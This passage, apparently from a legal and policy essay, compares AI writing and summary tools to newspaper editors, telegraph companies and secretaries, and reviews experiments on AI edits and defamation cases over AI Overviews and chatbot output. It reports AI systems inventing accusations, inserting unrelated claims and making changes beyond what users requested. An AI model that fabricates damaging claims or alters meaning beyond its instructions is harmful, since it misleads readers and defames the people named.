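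Companies can also add a bias, on purpose or by accident. Velez and colleagues recall that in May 2025 the chatbot Grok began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball and sinus treatment. People noticed at once because it was so clumsy. A writing assistant with a slight bias on one subject would be harder to catch, but judging by the eight-week study, it would also have much less effect.

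### Whether writers adapt to an AI editor

Nobody has yet shown that people learn to anticipate an AI editor as reporters learned to anticipate theirs, but some of the conditions for this exist. An assistant that always softens complaints is at least as consistent as a newspaper editor, and people who read a lot of its prose may start to imitate it, as new reporters imitated their paper.

Most of Breed's reasons for conforming don't apply to an AI assistant's edits, however. An assistant can't promote anyone, and few people feel they owe it anything. Reporters also saved themselves trouble by guessing what the boss wanted, whereas someone with an assistant can write carelessly and let it make the changes. People may be more likely to stop thinking about tone and depend on the assistant for it. This could be different at work, where an employer might set up the assistant to enforce a house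 style. Its edits would then carry the employer's authority, and staff who want to be promoted would have a reason to learn what it will change.

Researchers could test whether an editing assistant changes how people write. For a few months, one group would use an assistant that softens criticism, and another would use one that corrects only spelling. Both groups would then write complaints without an assistant. If the first group's complaints were milder, the assistant would have changed how they write. Comparing drafts with their edited versions would miss this change, because the assistant would have nothing to soften in a complaint the writer had already softened.

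## Whether an AI editor resembles a news editor, a telegraph company or a secretary

The case for applying press rules to AI editing is an argument by analogy:

1. News editors and wire agencies changed what readers saw in consistent ways.
2. Much of this was unintended, and readers had little chance of noticing it.
3. AI systems that edit text have similar effects.
4. They therefore need similar safeguards.

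The history, especially Whitney and Becker's experiment with Ohio editors, supports the claim about consistent effects fairly well. The claim about intention is only half true. Gieber's wire editors were mostly trying to fill their pages, but the publishers Breed described had a policy and expected staff to follow it. Intention affects which safeguards can work. A code of conduct or a libel suit can deter someone who slants copy on purpose, but someone has to measure an unintended slant before it can be corrected.

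The most thorough evidence for the claim about AI systems comes from the experiments in *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026). In the main experiment, 1,501 UK adults rated their agreement with political proposals, listed their reasons and wrote a paragraph about each proposal. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote another paragraph based on the person's rating, reasons or paragraph, and the person edited it until it reflected their opinion. About 10,000 other people rated the paragraphs without knowing that AI was involved.

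The AI-assisted paragraphs made their writers seem more confident (by 7.8 points on a 100-point scale), more extreme (by 4.5) and less angry (by 3.7). Readers' impressions changed on all 29 measures, and no two models had clear effects in opposite directions. The average change was 10.2 points when the model ghostwrote from the writer's list of reasons, but 4.8 when it edited a finished paragraph. The models date from mid-2025, so newer ones may behave differently.

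These writers came across as more extreme, whereas the heavy chatbot users studied by Abdulhai and colleagues wrote more neutral essays. This is probably because Röttger's models were given the writer's position and expressed it with more conviction, while people in Abdulhai's experiment could ask for help without taking a side. An AI system may therefore lean the same way each time it handles one kind of request, without having the fixed line of a partisan newspaper.

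The weakest part of the argument is the inference that similar effects call for similar safeguards. A printed correction is useful because the newspaper's readers all saw the same mistake. A wrong word in a telegram could ruin a merchant, but requiring telegraph companies to print corrections would have made no sense. The right safeguard depends on who controls the wording, who can check it and who is responsible for the result.

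### The editor and the telegraph company

A news editor can cut, reword or reject copy without the writer's agreement, and the publisher is responsible for what appears. A telegraph company had to deliver the customer's words unaltered. In 1852 the Maine Legislature set penalties of $20 to $100 for operators who deliberately falsified a dispatch.

Accidental changes were harder to deal with. The U.S. Supreme Court case *Primrose v. Western Union Tel. Co.* (1894) concerned Frank Primrose, a Philadelphia wool dealer who wired his agent in Kansas in a private code. "Bay" meant "I have bought", but between two Kansas telegraph offices it became "buy", which differs by one dot in the telegraph signal. The agent bought about 300,000 pounds of wool, and Primrose lost more than $20,000.

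Primrose had paid $1.15. For 50% more, the company would have telegraphed the message back to the sending office for comparison, which would have exposed the mistake. The terms on the form limited the company's liability for an unrepeated message to the price of sending it. The Court upheld this limit, with two justices dissenting. It reasoned that the sender knew best how much depended on the message, and could choose between a cheap service at his own risk and a safer, more expensive one. The operators couldn't read the code, so they couldn't tell how much a wrong vowel might cost.

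The extra payment would have protected Primrose by catching the error, not by compensating him for it. Even for repeated messages, the terms capped damages at fifty times the price, which was less than $100 here, and excluded any liability for errors in coded messages.

The Court also said that telegraph companies were not common carriers, although they had to serve all customers alike. A railway delivered the same crate it collected, but a telegraph company had to translate a message into other symbols, which made mistakes likely. An AI editor also produces new text instead of carrying the old text unchanged. But a telegram had one correct version, while a request to "make this friendlier" has no single correct result, so the telegraph standard can apply only to the parts of a text that the user did not ask to change.

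Maine's highest court had rejected the limit on liability in 1887, in *Ayer v. Western Union Telegraph Co.* Western Union had dropped the word "ten" from a Bangor lumber dealer's offer to sell laths at "two ten" a thousand. Justice Emery asked why a company should charge extra to guard against its own negligence. He held that the buyer could rely on the price in the telegram he received, because the dealer had chosen to use the telegraph. He also held that the company owed the dealer his $80 loss.

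Emery's rule suits AI writing assistants better than the one in *Primrose*. Recipients could rely on a message as they received it. The sender would be responsible to them for it, but could recover the loss from the provider if the provider had been careless. The argument for leaving the risk with the sender also assumed that he had a real choice of a safer service. Telegraph companies would repeat a message for a higher price, but few writing assistants offer anything like that.

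### The secretary

A secretary corrects and drafts letters on instruction, and the employer who signs them is responsible for them. In agency law, which covers people who act on someone else's behalf, the employer is the "principal" and the secretary is the "agent". *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) explains that a principal can be liable for harm an agent causes while doing the job. It adds that agents have to interpret even detailed instructions, so the result may not be what the principal expected.

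A writing assistant also works on request, and the author sends the result. But *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) points out that a human agent agrees to work under the principal's control and for the principal's benefit, while software makes no such agreement. According to *Governing AI Agents* (2025), the standard summary of American agency law states that a computer program cannot legally be an agent. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) therefore treats agency law as a guide to which harms to prevent, and advises against applying it directly.

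An AI assistant's lack of loyalty matters in practice. A good secretary learns when the boss means a letter to be harsh, whereas the AI's habits come mainly from a company that trained it to please users in general.

Schneier and Sanders (2026) argue in *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* that the law should treat an AI system as the agent of whoever deploys it. They wrote after a German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries. They reason that a company would be liable for mistakes in summaries written by its employees, so it should not escape liability by using software instead, because that would reward companies for replacing staff with machines.

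This is convincing for search summaries, because Google chooses the system, runs it and presents the result as its own. For a writing assistant, though, "whoever deploys it" could mean the tenant who pressed the button, an employer who installed the assistant, or the company that built it. If it means the tenant, the person who knows least about the system is responsible for all its faults. By comparison, a client who signs a letter written by an agency temp is responsible for it, but could reasonably blame the agency if all its temps made the same mistake.

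### A grammar fix, a change of tone, a summary and a translation

The closest comparison depends on what the AI system is doing.

| Case | Who decided on the change | Who can compare the versions | Closest comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requested grammar fix | The author | The author | Secretary |
| Unrequested change of tone | Usually the provider | The author, before sending | News editor |
| Summary the author never sees | Usually the provider | The recipient, by opening the original | News editor |
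| Translation | The sender or the recipient | Someone who reads both languages | Telegraph company |

A request to fix the grammar sets a clear limit on what the assistant may change. If the assistant keeps to that limit, the author is responsible for the text, as an employer is for a letter typed by a secretary. If it also reverses a premise, as happened in one of the student essays on self-driving cars, it has exceeded its instructions, and the provider should bear more of the responsibility.

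When an AI editor changes a text's tone without being asked, the author's instructions cannot justify the change. Whoever set the default made that editorial decision, usually the provider, but it could be an employer who wants every complaint to sound polite. Users may be warier of unrequested edits when the assistant shows them separately. In *Collaborative Document Editing with Multiple Users and AI Agents* (2025), people accepted AI suggestions that answered their own comments after about two minutes on average, and sometimes ignored unrequested ones when there were too many. A change of tone is easier to miss when it is part of an edit the user requested.

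A phone that summarises messages works for the recipient, rather like a secretary who sorts the post, and an employer who acts on a secretary's careless note is partly to blame. But this comparison doesn't account for the harm to Lee, whom the notification accused of theft, or to the tenant, who wrote something milder, because neither of them chose the phone's software. The provider decides how short the summary should be and what it should emphasise, as a newspaper does with its headlines, and it should answer for the result in the same way.

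Courts have had to decide whose words a translation contains. When a suspect speaks to the police through an interpreter, some American courts treat the interpreter as a "language conduit", so the English words count as the suspect's own. *A Defendant's Right to Confront His Translated Statements* (2014) notes that the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, disagrees. *Requiring the Police Interpreter's In-Court Testimony* reports that court interpreters in Massachusetts argued that the conduit theory wrongly presumes translation to be objective and precise.

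The Ninth Circuit decides case by case. According to the law firm Greg Hill & Associates, the court asks who supplied the interpreter, whether the interpreter had a motive to distort, how skilled they were, and whether people's later actions fitted the translation. In *United States v. Ulises Lucas-Hernandez* (2024), the court upheld a conviction for attempted illegal entry in which the translator was a Border Patrol agent.

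These questions also apply to AI translation. If the recipient's app translates a message automatically, the sender has less reason to answer for the wording than if the sender had ordered the translation. Senders often cannot read the result, so letting them review it offers little protection. They can have it translated back, much as Primrose could have had his telegram repeated, but this misses some errors, such as Havas's "adjutant", which would have been translated back into German as "adjutant".

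### How carefully people check AI edits

A reporter often first saw an editor's changes in print, whereas the user of a writing assistant can check the assistant's changes before anyone else reads the text. This would be the most important difference from the press if people did check them.

In the experiment by Röttger and colleagues, people edited the AI's paragraph only 23% of the time, and mostly made small changes. They preferred it to their own paragraph 63% of the time. The researchers then studied another 669 writers and showed some of them a warning, for instance that AI tends to make political opinions seem more extreme. The warnings made no reliable difference to how often people edited the AI's version or preferred it. Röttger and colleagues call human review "at best a weak safeguard".

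A low editing rate does not prove carelessness, because the writers may have had little to correct. Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026) addressed this problem in *Think Before You Accept* by planting mistakes. They gave 129 students at an American university eight AI suggestions each for improving a data analysis proposal. Four were sound, and four had serious flaws, such as an invented theory with fake references. Some students only had to accept or reject each suggestion, while the others also had to write a short reason.

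Every student was shown an on-screen notice that AI can make mistakes. Students who gave no reasons accepted 65% of the flawed suggestions, compared with 41% for those who had to give reasons. Both groups accepted more than 80% of the sound ones. Almost a third of the students who gave no reasons accepted all eight suggestions, typically in under a minute.

The students may not have known enough to recognise a fake theory, whereas the tenant knew that the police had only questioned Lee. People should find it easier to check a message about their own lives, but they may not be checking for accuracy. Writers interviewed for *Reactive Writers* (2026) tended to accept suggestions they broadly agreed with, even if the wording didn't match their exact thoughts. A tenant who already suspected Lee might accept "suspect" for that reason.

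People check more carefully when they have a reason to. When participants in *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026) edited AI text to match their own style, they reported correcting facts in about 31% of the documents. There is stronger evidence from medicine, where *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in real pilots used few AI-drafted replies and nearly always needed to edit them before sending. *For the record*, a review of automated medical notes, reports that human checking cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Omissions were harder to spot because the reader has to notice what is missing.

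Clinicians know their patients and are responsible for what they sign, which probably explains much of the difference. The evidence on review is therefore another reason to mark every change and, in a contract or a medical note, to ask users to decide on each one. For an ordinary email, written reasons would take too long. The evidence also weakens the case for treating a click on "accept" as proof that the author approved every word.

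Maine's law on electronic transactions gives companies a reason to let people correct mistakes. The Maine Legislature's *Effect of change or error* lets a person undo a mistake in an automated transaction if the system gave no opportunity to prevent or correct it. The person must report the mistake promptly and not have benefited from the deal. Unlike Western Union, a company cannot avoid this rule through its terms of service. The law covers the user's own mistakes in transactions, not an assistant's mistakes in letters, but legislators could extend the principle.

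### Privacy, scale and the missing profession

Most messages that AI systems edit are private, which weakens two of the remedies used for the press. A public correction cannot repair a message between two neighbours, and few people would want a complaints body to read their texts. Privacy strengthens the case for the telegraph operator's duties, which included secrecy as well as accuracy. The Maine Legislature's *Public Utilities & Carriers* statute provided for up to three months in prison for an operator who wilfully disclosed a private dispatch. Privacy is also a reason to keep the original draft on the author's device, where the author can use it to show what changed.

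An AI editor's output varies by user, so one bad edit is weak evidence about the system. Someone who complains about a newspaper can produce a copy, but two people who ask an AI editor for the same edit may get different wording. Even a consistent tendency affects writers unequally. In Röttger's experiment, AI assistance raised perceived confidence by 18.3 points for writers whose own paragraphs had seemed unsure, but by only 2.6 for those who already seemed confident. This variation weakens remedies that depend on one published text and strengthens the case for testing a system many times, with different kinds of writers.

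One fault can also repeat across millions of texts. Schneier and Sanders calculate that Google produces 16,000 summaries with errors every second, assuming a 10% error rate and five trillion searches a year. That figure is too high if many searches produce no summary, but even a small fraction of it would be far more than individual complaints could deal with.

The provider can fix such a fault for everyone at once, though it may not want to. Röttger and colleagues found that telling a model to preserve the writer's position did not reliably help. They then had the model write several versions and used a separately trained system to pick the one least likely to exaggerate. This cut the exaggeration by more than half, but writers preferred the AI's paragraph in only 48.8% of cases, down from 58.9%. A provider that made this change would risk losing users to one that did not. Scale therefore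 strengthens the case for putting duties on providers rather than relying on competition or on each user's vigilance.

AI editors don't belong to a profession in the way wire editors belonged to journalism. A copy editor who changes an author's meaning can expect colleagues to object. AI developers do write their own codes. Anthropic uses a published "constitution" to train its Claude models, which influences their work more directly than a newspaper's code influences a reporter's, but the company admits that Claude's outputs may not always follow it. Anthropic also wrote the constitution itself and can revise it, with no body of fellow editors to object. This strengthens the case for legal duties and outside tests over voluntary codes.

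## Who is liable for a rewritten statement

Anyone who repeats a defamatory statement, meaning a false one that damages somebody's reputation, is generally as liable as the person who made it first. Lawyers call this republication. Naming the source is no defence. A newspaper that prints "a neighbour says Lee stole the money" has to prove that Lee stole it, not just that the neighbour said so. Without this rule, people could safely spread any lie by attributing it to someone else. The law makes exceptions for fair reports of court hearings and similar official proceedings.

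If the rule applied to everyone in the chain, a newsagent would be liable for every story in every paper on the stand. Courts therefore hold distributors, such as newsagents, bookshops and libraries, liable only if they knew or should have known that an item was defamatory. In the English case *Vizetelly v. Mudie's Select Library* (1900), a lending library lost because it kept lending a book after the publisher had advertised for copies to be returned. Nobody at the library had the job of reading such notices.

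A newspaper that reprints agency copy falls between the newsagent and the original publisher. It chooses what to print but can't easily check a distant story. In *Layne v. Tribune Co.* (1933), the Florida Supreme Court held that a paper was not liable for printing a false agency dispatch unless it had been careless or reckless. The court reasoned that no newspaper could verify every dispatch and still publish promptly. Many American courts have since adopted this wire service defence, though English courts have not. The defence applies only if the agency is reputable, the paper had no reason to doubt the story, and the paper did not change it substantially.

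Under that last condition, the defence would probably have protected Mr. Gates when he trimmed an Associated Press story from the bottom, unless he cut the accused person's denial. If he had rewritten the opening and mistakenly called a witness a suspect, the defence would not have covered him because the mistake would have been his own.

### Headlines that the story corrects

A newspaper normally writes its own headlines, so it can't blame an agency for them. In October 1995, a week after a jury acquitted O. J. Simpson of two murders, the *National Examiner* ran the cover headline "COPS THINK KATO DID IT!" about Kato Kaelin, who had been Simpson's house guest. A smaller line said he feared the police wanted him for perjury, and the article on page 17 made clear that nobody suspected him of murder. In *Kaelin v. Globe Communications* (1998), the Ninth Circuit sent his libel claim to trial.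 The court held that a jury could take "it" to mean the murders, and could find the article too far from the cover to correct that impression.

The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, had taken a different view in *Charleston v. News Group Newspapers* (1995). The *News of the World* had printed pictures of two soap opera actors' faces on the bodies of people having sex. The text explained that a computer game had used the actors' faces without their consent. The actors argued that many readers would look only at the pictures and headlines. The Lords rejected the claim, holding that a publication has a single meaning, the one an ordinary reader would take from the whole article. Lord Nicholls warned that the result could be different if a paper hid the correction far down the text or on a later page.

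The outcomes differ partly because the British explanation was beside the pictures and the American one was 17 pages away. But the British rule leaves someone without a remedy even when many readers see only the headline. How the rule would affect an AI summary depends on what counts as the whole publication. A court might treat a notification and the message beneath it as one text, or an AI Overview and the web pages it links to.

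In all these cases, intermediaries lose protection as they add their own meaning. The newsagent adds none and is liable only if it had some warning. A newspaper that writes "Kato did it" in a headline has made a new statement, even if the story below it is accurate.

### Section 230 and the missing "not"

American courts at first applied the press rules to online services. In 1991, a federal court treated CompuServe like a library, because it had not reviewed what appeared on its forums. In 1995, a New York court treated Prodigy as a publisher, because it removed offensive posts. Moderating could therefore increase a company's liability, and Congress passed Section 230 partly to prevent this.

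Section 230 bars courts from treating an online service, or its user, as the publisher of information "provided by another information content provider". A content provider is anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), the Fourth Circuit held that the law also removes a distributor's duty to act after a warning. An American website can therefore select posts, and even ignore complaints about them, without becoming liable for what its users wrote.

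*Batzel v. Smith* (2003) concerned how much a service can edit someone's statement without becoming liable for it. Robert Smith, a handyman, emailed a network that covered stolen art. He said that the lawyer Ellen Batzel had boasted of descending from a Nazi leader, and that he thought her paintings were looted. Ton Cremers, who ran the network, made minor wording changes and sent the email to his subscribers. The Ninth Circuit held that neither the edits nor his decision to publish made Cremers the author. It sent the case back to determine whether Cremers could reasonably have thought that Smith meant the email for publication. One judge dissented in part, arguing that someone who selects a message and spreads it deserves no immunity.

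In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), the same court held that a service loses its protection if it materially contributes to what makes the content unlawful. Roommates.com, a flat-sharing site, lost protection for requiring users to state their sex, sexual orientation and whether they had children, and for matching them on the answers. The site remained protected for whatever users typed into an open comments box.

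The court also said that a site stays protected if it corrects spelling or trims a user's post for length. But in its example, a site that removes "not" from a user's statement that a named person "did not steal the artwork" is responsible for the libel. An assistant that changes "questioned" to "suspect" makes the same kind of change. The example supposes that the editor deleted the word on purpose, but under the statute, responsibility depends on who created the content, regardless of their reason.

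Baughman (2026), in *Defamation by chatbot*, argues that Section 230 doesn't protect AI companies from liability for text their systems generate, because the companies create that text. She represents a plaintiff in one of the lawsuits against Google, so she has an interest in the answer, but the law professor Eugene Volokh, whom she cites, reaches the same conclusion. AI companies may reply that their systems only remix what other people wrote. Volokh answers that people also speak by rearranging words they have met before, and they can still be liable for libel. Baughman reports that no court had explicitly extended Section 230's protection to generative AI by February 2026.

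The remix argument is stronger for editing than for a chatbot's inventions, because most of an edited text comes from the user. *Batzel* and *Roommates.com* are best read as protecting the provider from liability for the parts it passed on, but not for any accusation it added.

One American ruling comes close to this situation, since an advertiser who asks for help with an advertisement is in much the same position as the tenant who asked for help with a message. Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026), from a law firm, discusses *Bouck v. Meta*, in which a federal court in California let claims over advertisements on Meta's platforms proceed. The plaintiffs alleged that Meta's AI tools had generated text and images for the advertisements. The court considered this stronger than an earlier allegation that the tools had only optimised an advertisement's appearance, and it accepted that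 the AI tools could make Meta a "creator" of the content. Katten also cites *Suddeth v. Meta* (24 March 2026) on the general scope of Section 230. *Bouck* doesn't bind other courts, and the plaintiffs haven't yet proved their allegations.

### The Munich judgment

The most detailed ruling on an AI summary comes from Germany, where Munich Regional Court I (2026) ordered Google on 28 May to stop making a series of claims about two Munich publishers in its AI Overviews (case 26 O 869/26). When people typed "Verlagshaus24", one publisher's trading name, Google's autocomplete suggested adding *Betrugsmasche* ("scam"). In January 2026, the suggested search produced an overview that began "Yes, Verlagshaus24" and stated that the business was known for dubious practices. It linked the publishers to companies accused of trapping people in subscriptions and advised readers how to resist payment demands.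 A similar overview appeared six days later. Both cited a law firm's article that did not mention the publishers.

German law distinguishes between someone who causes a violation directly and one who only contributes to it. The Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, had put search engines in the second group. They have to act only after a specific warning about an obvious violation, because nobody could use the internet without them and they can't check every page they list. Google asked for the same treatment, but the court refused on three grounds.

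1. **Google's own words.** The overview did more than list links. It answered "yes", arranged the material under its own headings and gave advice. Google had introduced the AI and controlled its algorithms, so the result was Google's own statement.
2. **Claims found in no source.** None of the linked pages connected the publishers with the other companies. The court gave this ground the most weight.
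3. **A gap in protection.** The publishers could not sue the owners of the linked websites, who had never made these claims. If Google had to remove only obvious violations, a victim of a less obvious falsehood would have nobody to sue.

The second ground is the most persuasive, and it alone would settle most cases of invented or exaggerated claims. The first applies much more broadly, because every AI summary, even a faithful one, uses its own words and structure.

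The judgment shows how broadly the first ground can apply. Google pointed to online reviews in which customers complained about poor service and subscriptions they had paid for but not received. Some of the overview's claims, such as the one about ignored letters, may therefore have had a basis in real complaints. The court replied that reviews by unknown people did not prove those claims true, and that Google had made the claims its own by rewording them. This is the old rule about republication. A summary can report that some customers complained of getting no answer, but it is riskier to state as fact that the company ignores letters.

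Google also argued that sensible users know not to trust AI blindly and can check the links. The court responded with a concept from German press law, the *Titelseitenleser* or front-page reader, who glances at a magazine's cover but does not open it. If a headline makes a complete statement by itself, the publisher is liable for what this reader takes from it, whatever the article says. German courts had already applied this rule to teasers on websites and in apps. The court found that an AI Overview also made a complete statement by itself and contained no sign that it might be unreliable. It added that the feature would be much less useful if people had to check every link.

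This is closer to *Kaelin* than to *Charleston*, and it fits better with the evidence that few people read past a headline or summary.

The court treated the statement about dubious practices as an opinion, which German law protects even when it is harsh or badly argued. But this opinion rested on a false connection with other companies. The court also gave Google's freedom of expression less weight than usual, because an algorithm had produced the opinion and nobody at Google held it. That reasoning would not apply to a writing assistant, because its user may well believe what the edited text says.

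Two of the publishers' claims failed. One was about a statement that they worked with a debt collection agency. The court did not think the statement was damaging enough to make Google prove it true, and the publishers had not proved it false. The other was about a statement that they sold subscriptions and collected debts in a dubious way. The court said that neither overview contained this statement and that readers could at most have inferred it. The court seems to have been mistaken, because the first overview, as reproduced in the judgment, ends with almost exactly those words.

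The order did not depend on whether Google was at fault. It is an interim injunction, so Google has to stop making the claims or face a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation, but does not have to pay damages. The court left open whether Google's duty to check begins only with a complaint, because the publishers had complained twice. Their lawyers emailed Google on 2 February, and when Google replied that it could not process the email, they filled in the online form it directed them to. A search on 10 February still produced a similar text, and on 24 February Google asked for more information.

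Google told Reuters that it would appeal and called the errors "specific and narrow" (*Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable*, 2026). The judgment was not final when Connor reported the announcement on 12 June (*German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*, 2026), and no decision on appeal appears to have followed. Because the injunction is interim, an appeal would go no further than Munich's higher regional court.

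### Other German rulings

The Federal Court of Justice may consider the subject in another case. Vetrugno's *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks* describes a ruling of 12 May 2026 in which a higher court in Hamm held a company responsible for AI output under unfair competition law and allowed an appeal to the federal court. In September 2025, a Hamburg court had applied personality rights, which protect reputation, to a statement that a chatbot had invented.

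That same month, a Frankfurt court heard a surgeon's complaint about an AI Overview. According to PPC Land, a marketing news site, the court accepted that a false overview could unlawfully obstruct a business, but dismissed the case because this one was not false. Summaries that mislead by omission will often pass this test, as Bismarck's telegram would have.

On 1 June 2026, four days after the Munich judgment, a Berlin court sided with Google against a perfume maker that had objected to AI texts naming its brands and recommending cheaper imitations. The court held that users would see these texts as a way of presenting search results, and that Google had not used the brands in its own advertising. The law firm Grünecker, in *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), sees two competing views of AI search in these decisions and considers the Berlin court's view closer to how AI search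 works in practice. Another law firm, SKW Schwarz, thinks the decisions can be reconciled (*KI Flash*, 2026). The Berlin texts stayed close to the search results and linked each statement to one of them, while Google's overview in the Munich case added accusations.

SKW Schwarz has the better argument. The Berlin court was also deciding a trademark question, which depends on whether Google was promoting its own goods. A company can be responsible for a false sentence even if it isn't promoting its own goods.

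### American lawsuits over AI answers

The first American ruling also concerned a summary. The journalist Frederick Riehl used ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit over gun regulation, and the output stated that the plaintiffs had accused the radio host Mark Walters of embezzlement. Walters had nothing to do with the case. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI before trial. Riehl had seen warnings that ChatGPT could be wrong, had not believed the claim and had not published it. The court also found no evidence that OpenAI had been negligent, or that anyone there had reason to expect this particular error.

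*Walters* is therefore weak support for the idea that a warning protects an AI company in general. A customer who sees an AI answer about a local firm has less to compare it with than Riehl had. That is the situation in *Wolf River Electric v. Google*, which a Minnesota solar company filed in March 2025. PPC Land reports that Google's overviews falsely stated that the state's attorney general had sued Wolf River for deceptive sales practices. One of the cited sources was a press release about proceedings against other solar companies.

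Wolf River can identify customers who cancelled, including one with a $150,000 contract. It attributes $388,000 in terminated contracts to the false claims and is seeking more than $110 million in damages. Because it is a private company, it has to prove only negligence. Google said it had acted quickly to fix the problem, but on 11 November 2025 a search still returned the claim about a lawsuit. Users could see a notice calling the AI experimental only after clicking "Show more". The case was still pending in February 2026, and Wolf River has yet to prove its account.

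The activist Robby Starbuck is suing Google over 22 AI statements from August to October 2025, including false accusations of rape and an invented criminal record. Like the psychoanalyst Jeffrey Masson, he is a public figure, so he has the harder task of proving actual malice, meaning a knowing or reckless falsehood. In *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*, Judge Adams (2026) refused to dismiss the case on 24 July.

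The ruling decides less than the headlines suggested, because a Delaware court asks at this stage only whether a plaintiff could possibly win if the allegations are true. Google did not raise Section 230 in its motion and assumed for argument's sake that an AI statement can be defamatory. It relied on *Walters*, but Adams noted that the Georgia court had evidence about what the reader saw and believed, and that Delaware law does not require the reader to believe the statement. She wanted evidence about Google's warnings before deciding what difference they made.

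Starbuck based some of his allegations on the chatbot's own output, which said that it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users and that Google had deliberately biased it against him. Google objected that he could hardly call the chatbot's output habitually false and then rely on it. The judge let both allegations stand for now, but the output is poor evidence because a chatbot can invent a user count as easily as a criminal record. Starbuck's letters to Google's legal department matter more. He sent two before the 22 statements appeared, and if they described the same falsehoods, he may be able to show that somebody at Google knew about them.

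Other publishers can also spread false AI text. PPC Land describes a suit by the Irish broadcaster Dave Fanning against Microsoft and an Indian news outlet. The outlet had used a chatbot to produce an article that falsely linked Fanning to a sexual misconduct trial, and Microsoft's MSN portal carried it. An American portal that carried such an article could cite Section 230, but a newspaper that printed a chatbot's answer would have trouble using the wire service defence, because chatbots come with warnings that they make mistakes, which gives the paper a reason to doubt the answer.

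### Who answers for the message about Lee

All these cases concern text that a company showed to a reader. Courts have barely considered who is liable when a user sends a message that an AI system has edited, so the rules are only a rough guide to what would happen to the tenant.

English courts sort accusations into three levels of seriousness, which the Court of Appeal described in *Chase v. News Group Newspapers* (2002). Each AI edit moved the message about Lee to a more serious level.

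| Version | Wording | Most serious likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Tenant's draft | Police questioned Lee about the missing money | There are grounds to investigate Lee |
| Polished message | Police suspect Lee took the missing money | There are reasonable grounds to suspect Lee |
| Phone notification | Lee stole money | Lee is guilty |

The tenant published the accusation by sending the polished message, because a statement needs only one reader to count as published. The assistant chose the word "suspect", but the tenant could have noticed the change, knowing that the police had only questioned Lee. Failing to read the message before sending it would look like negligence in an American court.

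The tenant would still have some defences, none of which depends on AI. The law often protects honest statements between people who share an interest in the subject, such as neighbours who pay into the same fund. The tenant would lose this protection by sending something they knew was false. In England, Lee would also have to show serious harm to reputation, which is difficult when only one neighbour has read the message.

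Lee could also try to sue the company behind the assistant. The assistant showed its text only to the tenant, who knew the facts, just as ChatGPT showed its summary only to Riehl. Unlike Riehl, the tenant passed the text on, and the company could foresee this because people use writing assistants to write messages they will send. Section 230 might not protect the company either, as the example of the missing "not" suggests.

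The main obstacle would be proving fault, because one bad edit does not show that a company designed or tested its product carelessly. Lee would therefore have a better chance against the tenant, who could then try to recover the loss from the company, much as the Maine lumber dealer did from Western Union. The company's terms of service would often prevent that recovery.

In the phone notification example, the tenant did not call Lee a thief and is not normally responsible for a stronger accusation that someone else substitutes. The neighbour only received the accusation, though anyone who repeats "Lee stole money" at a residents' meeting becomes liable for it. If the company that supplied the summarising software isn't responsible either, nobody is, and that gap concerned the Munich court.

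The rest of the Munich court's reasoning also applies. The notification is in the software's own words, makes a claim found in no source and gives a hurried reader no reason to look further. But the company would have two arguments that Google lacked. First, the original message is one tap away, which might be enough for an English court that followed *Charleston*. Second, if the phone generates the summary itself, the company never sees the text and could argue that it supplied a tool and published nothing. The Munich court attributed the overview to Google because Google controlled the algorithms, and a phone company controls its summarising software in the same sense. No court seems to have decided whether such control is enough when the software runs on the reader's own device.

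### Fault, strict liability or a duty after notice

American defamation law mostly depends on fault, which suits a newspaper because somebody there wrote the story. According to Adams, a public figure suing a company has to show actual malice in the people responsible for the publication, but usually nobody at an AI company has read the text before the user does. Negligence is easier to prove, because a court can ask whether the company tested its system and fixed known faults. But the company holds the evidence, and someone in Lee's position is unlikely to pay for a lawsuit to get it.

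Under strict liability, the company is liable for a false statement however careful it was. English law traditionally treated newspapers this way. Victims don't have to prove what the company knew, and the company has a reason to reduce errors that only it can prevent. The burden on the company depends on the remedy. An order to stop making a false claim, as in Munich, is a modest burden even for a company that did nothing wrong. Damages for every inaccurate summary could be ruinous, given how many summaries these systems produce. It would make sense to grant orders without proof of fault but require at least negligence before awarding money.

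A duty to act after notice, like that of the lending library, is a compromise between the two. It gives the company a specific claim to check, and a company that ignores a clear complaint can no longer say it did not know. The duty should cover the claim itself rather than only one text, because an AI system writes a new answer to each search and the same claim can return in different words, as the publishers found after their first complaint. The Munich court also refused to limit the duty to obvious violations, because Google could compare the overview with its sources without contacting anyone.

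Notice hardly works for private messages, because Lee doesn't know about the notification and the neighbour may have no reason to doubt it. The company would have to find such errors through its own tests.

The main objection to any of these duties is that companies will become too cautious. Grünecker warns that treating every AI answer as the provider's statement could encourage overly restrictive moderation. The US Supreme Court had a similar worry about newspapers when it introduced the actual malice rule in *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964).

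The danger with editing is that the assistant weakens what people are trying to say. Someone who writes "my manager hit me" might get back "there was an incident with my manager". The manager could sue over an exaggerated accusation, but the writer has no comparable claim for a softened one. A company that wanted only to avoid lawsuits would therefore soften everything, and its users would sound less certain than they were about what had happened to them.

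The law could reduce this incentive by making the provider of a writing assistant liable only for meaning that the edit adds. A provider whose assistant left "my manager hit me" unchanged would then not be liable even if the accusation were false, because the user made it. The easiest way to avoid liability would be to preserve the user's claims, as a good copy editor does. Some companies might still refuse to edit accusations at all, which would be inconvenient, but the writer would at least know that nobody had changed the words.

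## What readers are told about who edited a text

Liability helps only after an edit has harmed someone, and only if the victim finds out. Disclosure is supposed to help earlier, by letting readers judge a text with some knowledge of where it came from. A notice can show who wrote the text, paid for it, or supplied it, or what somebody changed in it. The press developed a separate custom or rule for each of these.

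### Bylines, advertisements, credit lines and brackets

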